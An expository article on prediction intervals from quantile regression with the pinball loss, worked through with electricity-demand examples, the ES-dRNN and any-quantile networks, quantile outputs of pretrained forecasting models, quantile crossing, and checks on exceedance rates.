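# Prediction intervals from quantile regression with the pinball loss, and the tuning of quantile levels to reach target exceedance rates

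## What is a prediction interval, and why does the pinball loss produce one?

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future outcome with a stated probability. An electricity forecaster might give a single figure, called a point forecast, of 50 gigawatts (GW) for tomorrow's demand at 18:00, with a 90% prediction interval of 46 to 55 GW. A grid operator needs both to decide how much spare capacity to hold ready. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, wrote that these ranges are meant to show the likely uncertainty in a point forecast, and warned that they tend to be too narrow because models often forecast new data less well than their fit to past data suggests.

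Quantile regression is one of the most common ways to compute the two ends of the range, and a natural one for neural networks. The forecaster trains a model to minimise a loss function, which measures how bad each forecast was. This loss, usually the pinball loss, has its minimum at a chosen quantile of the outcome instead of at its average.

### Quantiles and the two ends of an interval

The q-quantile of an uncertain quantity is the value that the quantity falls below with probability q. The 0.5 quantile is the median. In forecasting, this probability depends on what the forecaster knows at the time, such as the hour, the weather forecast and last week's demand. Let F(t | x) be the probability that the outcome is at most t when the known inputs are x. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) defines the conditional q-quantile as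 the smallest t at which F(t | x) reaches q. For an outcome that varies continuously, this is the t where F(t | x) = q. The 0.05 quantile of demand on a mild Sunday in May therefore differs from the 0.05 quantile on a freezing Tuesday in January, and a good model has to estimate both.

A central 90% interval runs from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile, leaving a probability of 0.05 beyond each end. The interval's level is the upper quantile level minus the lower one. For example, the textbook chapter *Choice under uncertainty* combines 10% and 90% quantile forecasts into an 80% interval.

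Other ranges also hold 90% of the probability, such as the range between the 0.01 and 0.91 quantiles or the shortest range that holds 90%. The choice matters when the distribution is skewed. For example, an exponential distribution with mean 1 is concentrated near zero and has a long upper tail. Its central 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00. Its shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 2.30, which is about a fifth shorter, and all values outside it lie above it.

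Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, give a reason to prefer the central interval. They asked which kinds of interval have a loss function whose expected value is minimised only by the correct interval. The central interval has many such losses, because forecasting it amounts to forecasting two quantiles. They proved that the shortest interval has none over the classes of distribution that matter in practice. Nor does one exist if the interval is required only to hold 90% of the probability and no more than necessary. So a forecaster who wants to train a model by minimising a loss has to specify the two quantile levels, not just 90% coverage.

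For the same reason, it helps to count misses on each side separately. The exceedance rate of the lower bound is the share of outcomes below it, and the exceedance rate of the upper bound is the share above it. Coverage is the share between the bounds. An interval with 2% of outcomes below and 8% above has the same 90% coverage as one with 5% on each side, but an operator who relies on it to hold reserves against unexpectedly high demand will run short more often. Averages over time can also hide errors. If 10% of winter outcomes and no summer outcomes fall below the lower bound, and the two seasons are equally long, the rate for the year matches the 5% target. Statisticians call the yearly rate marginal and the seasonal rates conditional.

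The target level, τ, is the probability that a forecast quantile should have, such as 0.05 for the lower end of a 90% interval. The training level, q, is the number that the forecaster puts into the loss. The two are equal in the textbook account, but some forecasters who want 0.05 train at 0.035 because the model's exceedance rates come out wrong otherwise. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, use separate notation for the two levels, and one of their methods holds the target at τ and searches for an adjusted level to use in the loss. Forecasters also adjust the training level for point forecasts. *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) gives 0.45 to 0.49 as the typical training level for the ES-RNN, a model that combines exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network, instead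 of the 0.5 that corresponds to the median.

### From Boscovich to regression quantiles

Fitting a line by minimising absolute errors is older than least squares. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, traces it to Boscovich in the 18th century and later Laplace, who both required the errors to average zero and then chose the slope with the smallest sum of absolute errors. Edgeworth dropped that requirement in 1888, and in the same year wrote about asymmetric linear losses, which quantiles minimise. His regression method was little used until the 1950s, when researchers recognised it as a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers could solve.

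All of this concerned the median. Koenker knew of nobody who had thought it worthwhile to run regressions for other quantiles before he and Gilbert Bassett took up the idea in the mid-1970s. In *Regression Quantiles*, Bassett and Koenker (1978), usually cited as Koenker and Bassett, started from the fact that an ordinary sample quantile solves a simple minimisation problem. They replaced the single number in that problem with a linear function of the inputs and called the results regression quantiles. They also worked out how the estimates vary from sample to sample when the sample is large, which Koenker considered the hard part.

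Bassett and Koenker were interested partly in robustness. Least squares does well when errors follow a normal distribution but can do badly otherwise. They could build estimators from regression quantiles that were about as efficient as least squares in the normal case and much better in many others. Prediction intervals were a by-product, because the fitted 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles can serve as the two ends of an interval.

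### The pinball loss and its minimum

Let u be the forecast and y the outcome. The pinball loss at level q is

- q · (y − u) when the outcome is at or above the forecast,
- (1 − q) · (u − y) when the outcome is below it.

Econometricians call the pinball loss the check function. At q = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, whether the outcome is above or below the forecast. At q = 0.05, an outcome 1 GW below the forecast gives a loss of 0.95 and an outcome 1 GW above it gives a loss of 0.05, a ratio of 19 to 1. The forecast that minimizes the average loss is therefore far down in the distribution, where few outcomes fall below it. At q = 0.035, the ratio rises to almost 28 to 1, and the best forecast is lower still.

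The same trade-off appears in the newsvendor problem from operations research, in which a seller must choose how much to stock before knowing demand. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) mentions this problem as a case where the pinball loss balances the cost of unmet orders against the cost of inventory. If a missed sale costs 19 times as much as an unsold unit, the seller should stock the 0.95 quantile of demand.

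Why a quantile, exactly? Suppose the forecaster raises u by a tiny amount h. With probability 1 − F(u) the outcome lies above the forecast, the gap shrinks, and the loss falls by q·h. With probability F(u) the outcome lies below, the gap widens, and the loss rises by (1 − q)·h. The expected change is

h · [(1 − q)·F(u) − q·(1 − F(u))] = h · [F(u) − q].

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the forecast is F(u) − q. It is negative when F(u) is below q, so raising the forecast reduces the loss, and positive when F(u) is above q. The expected loss is therefore smallest where F(u) = q, which defines the q-quantile. Koenker reaches the same condition by writing the expected loss as two integrals and differentiating them.

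The argument doesn't require a normal distribution or any other particular shape. Only the probability on each side of u matters, not how far the outcomes are from u. If the highest demand on record had been twice as high, the 0.05 quantile would be the same, but the average would be higher.

Expected loss over all situations is the average of the expected losses within each, so a model that can choose its forecast freely for every set of inputs does best by choosing the conditional quantile each time. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, state that where the quantile is unique, the conditional quantile function is the only function that attains the minimum, apart from differences on inputs that have probability zero. This result assumes that the loss is averaged over the true distribution and that any function can be chosen,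 so a particular model fitted to a finite sample may not give the exact conditional quantile.

The pinball loss is the simplest member of a family of losses that are minimized at a quantile. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) collects the known results about this family. For any strictly increasing g, one can replace the difference between forecast and outcome with the difference between g(forecast) and g(outcome), and the minimum stays at the quantile. An asymmetric squared loss instead has its minimum at an expectile, a generalization of the mean that in general has no fixed share of outcomes below it. Koenker's survey also uses the fact that quantiles, unlike means, are preserved under increasing transformations. A forecaster can train on the logarithm of demand, find the 0.05 quantile there, and take the exponential to get the 0.05 quantile of demand.

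### Ten numbers by hand

Here are ten invented values for demand at 18:00 on ten comparable weekdays, in GW and in ascending order: 41, 44, 46, 47, 49, 50, 52, 53, 56, 62. Which single forecast has the lowest total pinball loss at q = 0.25?

Try 46. Seven outcomes lie above it, by 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 10 and 16, which add up to 47. Two lie below it, by 5 and 2, which add up to 7. The total loss is 0.25 × 47 + 0.75 × 7 = 17.0. The same sum for other candidates gives:

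| Forecast (GW) | Total distance to outcomes above | Total distance to outcomes below | Total loss at q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 90 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 44 | 63 | 3 | 18.0 |
| 46 | 47 | 7 | 17.0 |
| 47 | 40 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 50 | 23 | 23 | 23.0 |

The total loss is lowest at a forecast of 46 GW, the third-lowest of the ten outcomes. Two outcomes lie below 46 and three lie at or below it, so the share of outcomes at or below the forecast rises past a quarter there. The slopes on either side match the derivation. Between 44 and 46, two outcomes are below the forecast, and each extra GW changes the total loss by 10 × (0.2 − 0.25) = −0.5. Between 46 and 47, three are below it, and each extra GW changes the total loss by 10 × (0.3 − 0.25) = +0.5.

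At q = 0.2 the slope between 44 and 46 is zero, so every forecast in that range is equally good, and by convention statisticians report the lowest. At any level between 0 and 0.1 the best forecast is 41, the lowest value in the sample, so ten observations cannot distinguish q = 0.05 from q = 0.035. Training at these two levels gives different forecasts only when there are enough outcomes, or enough similar situations, for a few of them to lie between the two quantiles.

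### The same balance in a fitted line

Suppose now that the forecast is a line, or a plane in several inputs, with an intercept. Changing the intercept shifts the whole line up or down, so the argument about the tiny shift h applies again, with counts of training points in place of probabilities. At the minimum, no shift reduces the loss, so (1 − q) times the number of points below the line roughly equals q times the number above. A share of about q of the points therefore lies below the line, and about 1 − q lies above it.

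The share of training points below the fitted line can differ from q only because some points lie exactly on the line. Koenker shows that with n training points and p coefficients, the number N of points strictly below the line satisfies N/n ≤ q ≤ (N + p)/n, unless more than p points happen to fall on one plane. For a year of hourly data (8,760 points), 20 coefficients and q = 0.05, N must lie between 418 and 438. Between 4.8% and 5.0% of the training points therefore fall below the line, whatever the data look like and however badly a linear model suits them.

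Each input adds a condition that the fit must meet. If one input marks weekends, the forecaster can shift the weekend part of the fit separately, so minimizing the loss also makes the share of weekend points below the line about q. This share is not guaranteed for situations that no input marks. For example, a linear model with temperature as an input but no information about public holidays may have far too many holiday outcomes below its lower bound, even if the share over the whole year is correct.

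This holds for the points used in fitting. On new data, the share of outcomes below a fitted quantile can differ, because the model also fits some of the noise in its training points. Bai and colleagues proved that in a simple linear setting this leaves too few new outcomes below a fitted upper quantile, for example fewer than 95% below the 0.95 quantile.

### How flat the loss is near its minimum

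The derivative F(u) − q is zero at the quantile and changes slowly around it. How slowly depends on the density f, which measures how thickly outcomes cluster at a given value and is the slope of F. If the forecast misses the quantile by a small amount δ, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by about

½ · f(u) · δ².

For a small error δ in the estimated quantile, the expected pinball loss rises approximately in proportion to δ², so halving the error reduces the increase to a quarter. The increase is also proportional to the density of outcomes at the quantile. For a normal distribution, the density at the 0.05 quantile is about a quarter of the density at the median, so the same error raises the expected loss by only about a quarter as much.

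Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2004), in *Quantile Regression under Misspecification, with an Application to the U.S. Wage Structure*, proved an exact version for linear models that may have the wrong shape. The line that minimises expected pinball loss also minimises a weighted average of squared distances from the true conditional quantile. The weight is an average of the density between the fitted and true values, counting more heavily near the true one, and is close to ½·f for small errors. This weighting explains where a model that cannot be right everywhere will be least wrong. An error of a given size in megawatts adds most to the expected loss where demand varies little, such as on a quiet summer night, because the density is high there. The order is reversed for errors measured as exceedance rates. A small error ε in the rate corresponds to δ = ε/f and adds about ε²/(2f)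 to the expected loss, which is larger where outcomes spread widely.

We can calculate this flatness for a lower bound u when the outcome has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The expected pinball loss at level q is φ(u) + u·(F(u) − q), where φ is the normal density and F is the cumulative distribution function. At the target level of 0.05, the correct lower bound is −1.645.

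| Share of outcomes below the bound | Bound | Expected loss at q = 0.05 | Increase over the minimum | Error in exceedance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −1.960 | 0.1074 | 4.2% | half the target |
| 0.035 | −1.812 | 0.1044 | 1.3% | 30% too low |
| 0.050 | −1.645 | 0.1031 | none | none |
| 0.070 | −1.476 | 0.1048 | 1.6% | 40% too high |
| 0.100 | −1.282 | 0.1114 | 8.0% | twice the target |

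Issuing the 0.035 quantile instead of the 0.05 quantile raises the expected loss by 1.3%, but makes the exceedance rate 30% too low. The approximation ½·f·δ² gives a loss increase of 1.4%, which is slightly too high because the density decreases further below the bound.

Other influences on the loss can easily hide a difference of one or two per cent. Expected loss is proportional to the spread of the outcomes around the forecast. Suppose one model has exactly the right exceedance rate, while a second uses the weather data slightly better, so its errors have a 2% smaller spread, but places the lower bound at the 0.035 quantile. The second model's expected loss is 0.98 × 0.1044, or about 0.102, compared with 0.103 for the first. Anyone choosing by pinball loss would pick the second model, which may be better for many purposes, even though its exceedance rate differs from the stated one. The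 same applies to the interval score, a common measure of interval quality, because it is a multiple of the sum of the two pinball losses.

Because the average loss is nearly flat near its minimum, moving a training level from 0.05 to 0.035, or back, changes the loss at the target level very little. A forecaster can therefore adjust the training level to correct an exceedance rate without losing much accuracy, as measured by that loss.

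Steinwart and Christmann bounded the distance between a model's estimate and the true quantile in terms of how much the model's loss exceeds the minimum. In the usual case, where the density near the quantile stays above some positive value, the distance is at most a constant times the square root of this excess loss. Halving the bound therefore requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. The constant grows as the density near the quantile falls, so the guarantee is weakest for the extreme quantiles that intervals rely on. If the density shrinks to zero at the quantile, a higher root replaces the square root, which weakens the guarantee further.

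So far the loss has been an average over the true distribution. On a finite data set, a lower loss can come with a less accurate exceedance rate. Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Pinball Loss* that for any model whose quantiles have exactly the right shares of a finite data set below them, another model has a lower pinball loss on the same data at every level, but worse shares. For example, a model flexible enough to pass through every outcome has zero loss at every level, but its 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles are equal, so its interval has no width.

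The proof shows only that such a model exists, not that training will find one. Chung and colleagues give a synthetic example in which training with the pinball loss only partly succeeded. The test loss kept falling while the shares of outcomes below the forecast quantiles drifted away from the quantile levels. At the point where they would have stopped training based on validation data (data held out from fitting and used to choose settings), the quantiles were too close together for the true level of noise. They report that regularisation, the standard remedy of penalising overly flexible fits, did not solve the problem.

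## How does a neural forecaster learn an interval?

A neural network outputs a list of numbers, and at the start of training none of them is a lower or upper bound. Each output is given a pinball loss at a chosen level, and training moves it towards the matching quantile. ES-dRNN (Smyl, Dudek and Pełka, 2021), a model for day-ahead electricity demand, does this for three levels at once. It combines exponential smoothing, which tracks a series with weighted averages that favour recent values, with a recurrent neural network, which processes a series step by step and passes an internal state from each step to the next.

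### Thirty-five countries, one model

Smyl and colleagues used hourly electricity demand in 35 European countries from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. They fitted the model on 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 2018, forecasting all 24 hours of each day from data up to the midnight before. Albania has no data for 2016. In the test year, Estonia and Italy have no data for December and Latvia has none for November or December, which leaves about 304,000 hourly outcomes. The only inputs are past demand and the calendar, so the intervals have to allow for the next day's weather and everything else unknown at midnight.

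All countries share one set of network weights, although their demand patterns differ. In Norway, Sweden, Finland and France, the yearly cycle accounts for more than 60% of the variance. Spain, Greece and Italy have a stronger half-yearly cycle, because tourism raises demand in summer. Two years of data contain only about two winters per country, but training on all countries together gives the network more examples of each situation.

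### Removing the weekly pattern

Exponential smoothing splits each series into a level and a set of 168 seasonal factors, one for each hour of the week. A factor of 1.15 for Tuesday at 18:00 means that demand at that hour is usually 15% above the level. After each hour, the model updates both parts:

- new level = α · (demand / seasonal factor) + (1 − α) · old level,
- next week's factor = β · (demand / new level) + (1 − β) · this week's factor.

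The weights α and β start at about 0.03 and 0.57, so the level moves slowly while the seasonal factors adapt within a few weeks. Most smoothing methods keep these weights fixed, but in ES-dRNN the network outputs a correction to each one every day. Training adjusts the smoothing and the network together.

The smoothing helps only a little. When Smyl and colleagues removed it, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of the central forecasts rose from 2.23% to 2.27%. It rose more, to 2.35%, when they kept the smoothing but removed the calendar, the level and the seasonal factors from the network's inputs.

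### From 74 outputs to megawatts

For each forecast day, the network receives the previous 168 hours of demand. The model first divides each value by the average of those 168 hours and by the seasonal factor, then takes the logarithm:

x = log(demand / (weekly average × seasonal factor)).

An x of 0.05 means that demand was about 5% higher than expected from the average and the time of the week. The logarithm also keeps outliers from disrupting training. Besides these 168 values, the network receives the seasonal factors for the coming day, the logarithm of the weekly average, and codes for the day of the week, the day of the month and the week of the year.

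The network moves forward one day at a time through three recurrent layers. Each layer combines its state from the day before with its state from two, seven or four days back, depending on the layer. A final linear layer outputs 74 numbers: 24 central forecasts, 24 lower bounds, 24 upper bounds and the two smoothing corrections.

The model converts each forecast back to megawatts (MW) by taking its exponential and multiplying by the weekly average and the seasonal factor. Suppose the weekly average is 20,000 MW, the factor for 18:00 is 1.15, and the network outputs −0.05, 0.01 and 0.06 for that hour. The lower bound is exp(−0.05) × 20,000 × 1.15, or about 21,880 MW. The central forecast is about 23,230 MW and the upper bound about 24,420 MW. The bounds lie at different distances from the central forecast because the network outputs each one separately instead of adding and subtracting a common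 margin.

Smyl and colleagues trained 100 such networks from different random starting weights and averaged their forecasts. The averaged forecast had a MAPE of 2.23%, compared with 2.36% for a single network and 2.48% for the best of 13 comparison methods.

### Three pinball losses in one

The loss for each hour is

ρ(central) + γ · [ρ(lower) + ρ(upper)],

where ρ is the pinball loss at the level of the output in question. The textbook levels for a 90% interval would be 0.5, 0.05 and 0.95. Smyl and colleagues used 0.49, 0.035 and 0.96, which they had reached by experiment. No term in the loss measures coverage or width, so the two outer levels alone determine how wide the interval should be.

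In the example above with the textbook levels and γ = 0.3, a demand of 24,600 MW would fall just above the upper bound. The model divides the demand and the three forecasts by the weekly average before computing the losses, which gives 1.230 for the demand and 1.094, 1.162 and 1.221 for the forecasts. The central loss is 0.5 × 0.068 = 0.034. Before multiplying by γ, the loss is 0.05 × 0.136 = 0.007 for the lower bound and 0.95 × 0.009 = 0.008 for the upper bound. The upper bound has the larger loss even though the demand is 15 times as far from the lower bound.

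The weight γ sets how much the interval counts relative to the central forecast. Smyl and colleagues chose 0.3 using the rule of thumb that the two weighted interval losses should total 10–20% of the central loss. If the errors are normally distributed and the quantiles are correct, the expected central loss is 0.399 standard deviations and each expected interval loss is 0.103, so the weighted interval losses total 0.3 × 0.206 / 0.399, or 15% of the central loss.

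They call γ insensitive and write that a value of 1 would have made little difference, though they report no experiment on it. There is good reason to expect little difference, because multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not move its minimum. If the network could set all three outputs freely, each loss would reach its minimum at its own quantile for any positive γ. The value of γ matters only because the outputs share most of their weights, so a change that improves one may worsen another.

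Dividing by the weekly average matters more, because one model serves many countries. Across the same 35 countries, average demand ranges from 383 MW in Montenegro to 58,941 MW in Germany, according to *Any-Quantile Probabilistic Forecasting of Short-Term Electricity Demand* (Smyl, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2024). The pinball loss is proportional to the size of the error, so in megawatts a 2% error in Germany would count 154 times as much as a 2% error in Montenegro. The network would fit the largest countries, and the smallest would have almost no influence on training. After the division, equal percentage errors count about equally.

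Dividing by the weekly average does not change the target quantile, because the average is known when the forecast is made and is therefore a constant for that forecast. One of the networks in the 2024 work is instead trained on the pinball loss divided by actual demand, which gives low outcomes extra weight and slightly lowers the forecast that minimizes the loss. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 3% of demand, a lower bound trained this way at 0.05 has about 4.7% of outcomes below it, and an upper bound trained at 0.95 has about 5.3% above it. The shift is small for electricity demand but grows with the relative spread of the outcomes.

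### Why quantiles survive a logarithm

ES-dRNN can forecast logarithms because increasing transformations preserve quantiles. Demand is below 50 GW exactly when its logarithm is below log 50, so the two events have the same probability.

Unlike quantiles, means are not preserved by taking logarithms and then exponentiating the result. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 40 or 90 GW. The mean is 65 GW, but the exponential of the mean logarithm is 60 GW. When logarithms follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the mean is higher than the exponential of the mean logarithm by a factor of exp(σ²/2). At σ = 0.03, typical of day-ahead demand, the mean is only 0.05% higher, but at σ = 0.5, which might suit the sales of a single product, it is 13% higher. A forecaster who trains on logarithms with squared error therefore has to make a correction that the pinball loss does not require.

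The target quantile is also the same whether training compares forecast and outcome before or after the transformation. ES-dRNN takes the exponential first and computes the loss on normalised demand. Other models compute the loss on the transformed scale, where large errors count for less. This choice affects how a model distributes its errors when it cannot be right everywhere.

A decreasing transformation reverses the quantile levels, so the 0.1 quantile of a series with its sign flipped is minus the 0.9 quantile of the original. Sums are a bigger problem, because adding 24 hourly lower bounds does not give the 0.05 quantile of the day's total demand unless the errors in all the hours move together. If the errors were independent and normal with equal spread, the summed bound would be almost five times as far from the centre as it should be. A set of 90% hourly intervals also does not have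 a 90% chance of containing all 24 outcomes, and with independent errors it would do so on only 8% of days.

### Many levels and many hours at once

Three levels are enough for one interval, but users often want several intervals or an approximation to the whole distribution, so the network usually outputs more quantiles. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) arranges the output as a matrix with one row for each future time step and one column for each quantile level, and the loss combines the pinball losses of all the cells. ES-dRNN's 72 forecasts form such a matrix, with 24 rows and three columns.

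Neural forecasters have used quantile regression since at least 2017, when Wen and colleagues introduced MQ-RNN, a recurrent network. Lim and colleagues also used it in the Temporal Fusion Transformer, published in 2021. *Chronos* (2024) cites both as standard examples and contrasts them with models that output the parameters of a fixed distribution, such as a normal or Student's t. The Temporal Fusion Transformer applies a linear layer to its final internal state to get all the quantiles, and training minimises their pinball losses together. The user has to interpolate to get a quantile between two that the model outputs.

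*Chronos* instead divided the range of values into bins and predicted the probability of each bin, as a language model predicts the next word. Its loss did not account for the fact that neighbouring bins hold similar values, whereas the pinball loss depends on the distance between forecast and outcome.

### Networks that take the level as an input

A forecaster whose network has fixed outputs has to retrain it to switch from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.035 quantile. Smyl and colleagues avoided this in their any-quantile networks by making the quantile level an input. For each training example, they drew a level q at random, gave it to the network along with the demand history, and computed the pinball loss at q. After training, a user can request the 0.05 quantile, the 0.035 quantile or any other from the same network.

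If q is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected training loss is the pinball loss averaged over all levels. This is half the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard measure of the accuracy of a whole forecast distribution. One of the two any-quantile networks, based on N-BEATS, was trained on levels drawn this way. The other, related to ES-dRNN, was trained on levels drawn from a Beta(0.3, 0.3) distribution, which produces more values near 0 and 1. About 23% of its levels were below 0.05, compared with 5% under uniform sampling. Smyl and colleagues suspected that the network's activation functions, which flatten out at large values, made the extreme quantiles hard to reach. Sampling these quantiles more often also improved the CRPS. Like γ, the sampling distribution changes how much each level counts in training but not the quantile that minimises the loss at that level.

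Forecast accuracy depends on where the quantile level q enters the network. Appending q to the raw demand history in N-BEATS gave a CRPS of 285, because a number between 0 and 1 has little effect next to demand values in the thousands. Scaling the history first reduced the CRPS to 216. Feeding q into every block of the network gave 211, and feeding it into an extra block at the end gave 213. The last option takes much less computation when a user wants many levels, because the network processes the history only once.

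On the 35 countries, now with a two-day horizon and training data from 2006 onwards, the two networks reached a CRPS of 196 and 211. The best of the other methods scored 293 and the Temporal Fusion Transformer 326. These margins probably overstate the benefit of the any-quantile method, because the neural comparison models came from a general software package with little adaptation to electricity demand and differed from the new networks in many ways besides their handling of quantile levels. Smyl and colleagues also give 2017–2018 as the validation period, which overlaps the 2018 test year. Unless this is a misprint, they chose the settings partly on test data.

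### The quantile outputs of pretrained models

Since about 2023, several groups have trained large forecasting models on big collections of time series from many fields. A user can apply such a model to a new series without further fitting. Most of the recent models learn to predict quantiles by minimizing the pinball loss, but they offer different quantile levels.

Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) changed to quantile outputs in *Toto 2.0* because of two problems with their earlier model, which output a mixture of Student's t distributions. It became numerically unstable as they scaled it up, and it diverged when predictions came close to zero. Quantile outputs avoided both problems but made training harder in another way. The slope of the pinball loss is the same whether a forecast is wrong by 1 MW or by 1,000 MW, so it shows which way to move the forecast but not how far. Khwaja and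 colleagues argue that this weakens AdamW, the usual optimiser, and they trained most of the network with a different one.

*Moirai 2.0* (2025) presents the pinball loss as a way to optimise directly for the CRPS. For long horizons, the model has to use its own forecasts as inputs. According to *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026), Moirai 2.0 continues the series from several quantiles and then reduces the results to the original set of levels, which preserves more of the uncertainty than continuing from the median alone.

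*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) includes the extreme quantile levels 0.01 and 0.99 to cover rare events better. It standardises each series and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is nearly linear around zero and behaves like a logarithm for large values, but also accepts negative numbers. The model computes its loss on that scale and then transforms the quantiles back to the original scale. *TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same transformation with evenly spaced levels, and applies the pinball loss at every time step of the training series instead of only at the end.

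Some of the newest models fix the quantile levels, and others accept any level. ci-proto, from *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026), has a separate linear output for each of nine levels. It also forecasts the series with its sign flipped, maps the result back and averages the two forecasts. In *Aurora-X* (2026), Wu, Guo and colleagues instead give the model the level as an input, as in the any-quantile networks, and draw the levels uniformly during training. They compared this output with fixed quantiles and two other kinds of output on the accuracy of the median forecast, which does not show which kind places the outer quantiles best.

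| Model | Levels in the output | Widest central interval available directly |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 | 80% |
| Toto 2.0 | 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 | 80% |
| ci-proto | 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 | 80% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, …, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 | 98% |
| Aurora-X | any level between 0 and 1 | no fixed limit |

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes the loss of Google's TimesFM 2.0 as a combination of squared error and quantile loss, so the model is trained to predict a mean as well as quantiles. Wu and colleagues list its successor, TimesFM 2.5, among the models that offer continuous quantile functions or sampling.

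A user who needs a 90% interval therefore cannot read it directly from a model with nine levels. Extending a straight line through the 0.2 and 0.1 quantiles to 0.05 puts the bound too close to the centre, because quantiles spread out faster towards the tail. For a normal distribution, 6.7% of outcomes would fall below that bound instead of 5%. Interpolating between tail quantiles puts the bound too far out. Chronos-2 outputs the 0.05 quantile directly, but a 95% interval needs the 0.025 quantile, which has to be interpolated between 0.01 and 0.05. Even if both quantiles were exact, only 1.9% of normally distributed outcomes would fall below the interpolated bound, instead of 2.5%.

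### When quantiles cross

A network can estimate a 0.9 quantile that is lower than its estimate of the median, although the true 0.9 quantile never is. *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining* (2026), a paper on share prices, gives the example of forecasts of 95, 105 and 100 at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. This problem, called quantile crossing, can happen whenever a model estimates the quantiles as separate outputs, because nothing forces them to stay in order. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) points out that crossed quantiles imply negative probabilities for some ranges of outcomes. If the lower end of a prediction interval is above the upper end, the interval contains no values.

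Estimated quantiles are more likely to come out in the wrong order when their levels are close together. For a normal distribution, the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles are 3.3 standard deviations apart, while the 0.50 and 0.51 quantiles are only 0.025 apart. Estimation errors of a twentieth of a standard deviation could easily reverse the second pair but not the first. Nothing in ES-dRNN's output layer or loss keeps its three forecasts in order, but its levels are so far apart that it hardly needs such a constraint, whereas a network that outputs a hundred levels does.

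Sorting is the simplest remedy for quantile crossing. For each hour, the forecaster sorts the quantile forecasts in ascending order and reassigns them to the levels, so that 95, 105, 100 becomes 95, 100, 105. Both Toto 2.0 and ci-proto do this. *Joint Quantile Shrinkage* (2025) uses sorting to measure crossing as the share of quantiles that have to move.

Sorting never increases the total pinball loss. Suppose the forecast at a lower level q₁ is a, the forecast at a higher level q₂ is b, and a is greater than b. Exchanging them reduces the sum of the two losses by exactly

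(q₂ − q₁) · (a − b),

whatever the outcome turns out to be. In the share-price example, the reduction is 0.4 × 5 = 2. If the outcome is 102, the two losses add up to 3.3 before the exchange and 1.3 after it.

The benefit of sorting varies widely in practice. Without it, the CRPS of Smyl and colleagues' recurrent any-quantile network rose from 196 to 264, while the MAPE of its median forecasts hardly changed. Sorting made practically no difference to their N-BEATS version, and they left the reason for future work. Sorting also cannot correct every error in exceedance rates, because it rearranges the same forecast values and so does not change how many lie above a given outcome. If a model's quantiles are too low on average across all levels, they will still be too low on average after sorting.

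A related method replaces the forecasts with the closest sequence that never decreases. It turns 95, 105, 100 into 95, 102.5, 102.5, averaging the two out-of-order values instead of swapping them.

Other remedies act during training. One is to add a penalty to the loss whenever a lower quantile exceeds a higher one, for example in proportion to the overlap. The true quantiles never cross, so they incur no penalty and remain the target of training. Smyl and colleagues note that penalties make crossing rarer but cannot rule it out.

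A monotone output layer prevents quantiles from crossing. The network outputs the lowest quantile and then a series of steps, which a function such as the exponential makes positive. Each quantile is the previous one plus the next step, so the order is always right. The drawback is that the quantiles can no longer move independently, so an error in one step shifts every quantile above it unless later steps compensate. If the network takes the level as an input, the designer instead has to restrict the weights so that the output can only rise as the level rises. Aurora-X has no such explicit constraint and relies on training to keep its quantiles in order.

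## How is it checked whether an interval's exceedance rates are right?

The forecaster first counts how many outcomes in a test period fell below the lower bound, inside the interval and above the upper bound, then divides each count by the number of forecasts. For a 90% interval, the shares should be about 5%, 90% and 5%. The test period has to be separate from the data used for fitting and tuning, because minimising the pinball loss pushes the share of training points below a fitted quantile towards the quantile level used in training, even when the model is poor.

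The exceedance rate needs to be checked separately on each side, because an interval can have the right coverage and still lie too low. For example, an interval with 2% of outcomes below it and 8% above has the same 90% coverage as one with 5% on each side. Adjusting the two training levels also requires both rates, since each level moves one bound.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect 0.05 quantile will not have exactly 5% of outcomes below it in every test period. If n outcomes are independent and each has probability τ of falling below the bound, the exceedance rate varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of

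√(τ(1 − τ)/n).

If the 8,760 hours in a year were independent, the exceedance rate at τ = 0.05 would have a standard error of 0.23 percentage points, so it would lie between 4.5% and 5.5% in about 95% of years.

The hours of a real year are not independent, because a warm front that arrives early pushes demand the same way for many hours. In the extreme case, either all 24 hours of a day are exceedances or none are, so the year holds only 365 independent outcomes. The sampling error is then 1.14 percentage points, about five times as large as with independent hours. For cases in between, suppose the exceedances of any two hours of the same day have correlation r and different days are independent. The variance of the rate is then 1 + 23r times its value for independent hours. At r = 0.3, the 8,760 hours give the same sampling error as about 1,100 independent hours, 0.65 percentage points.

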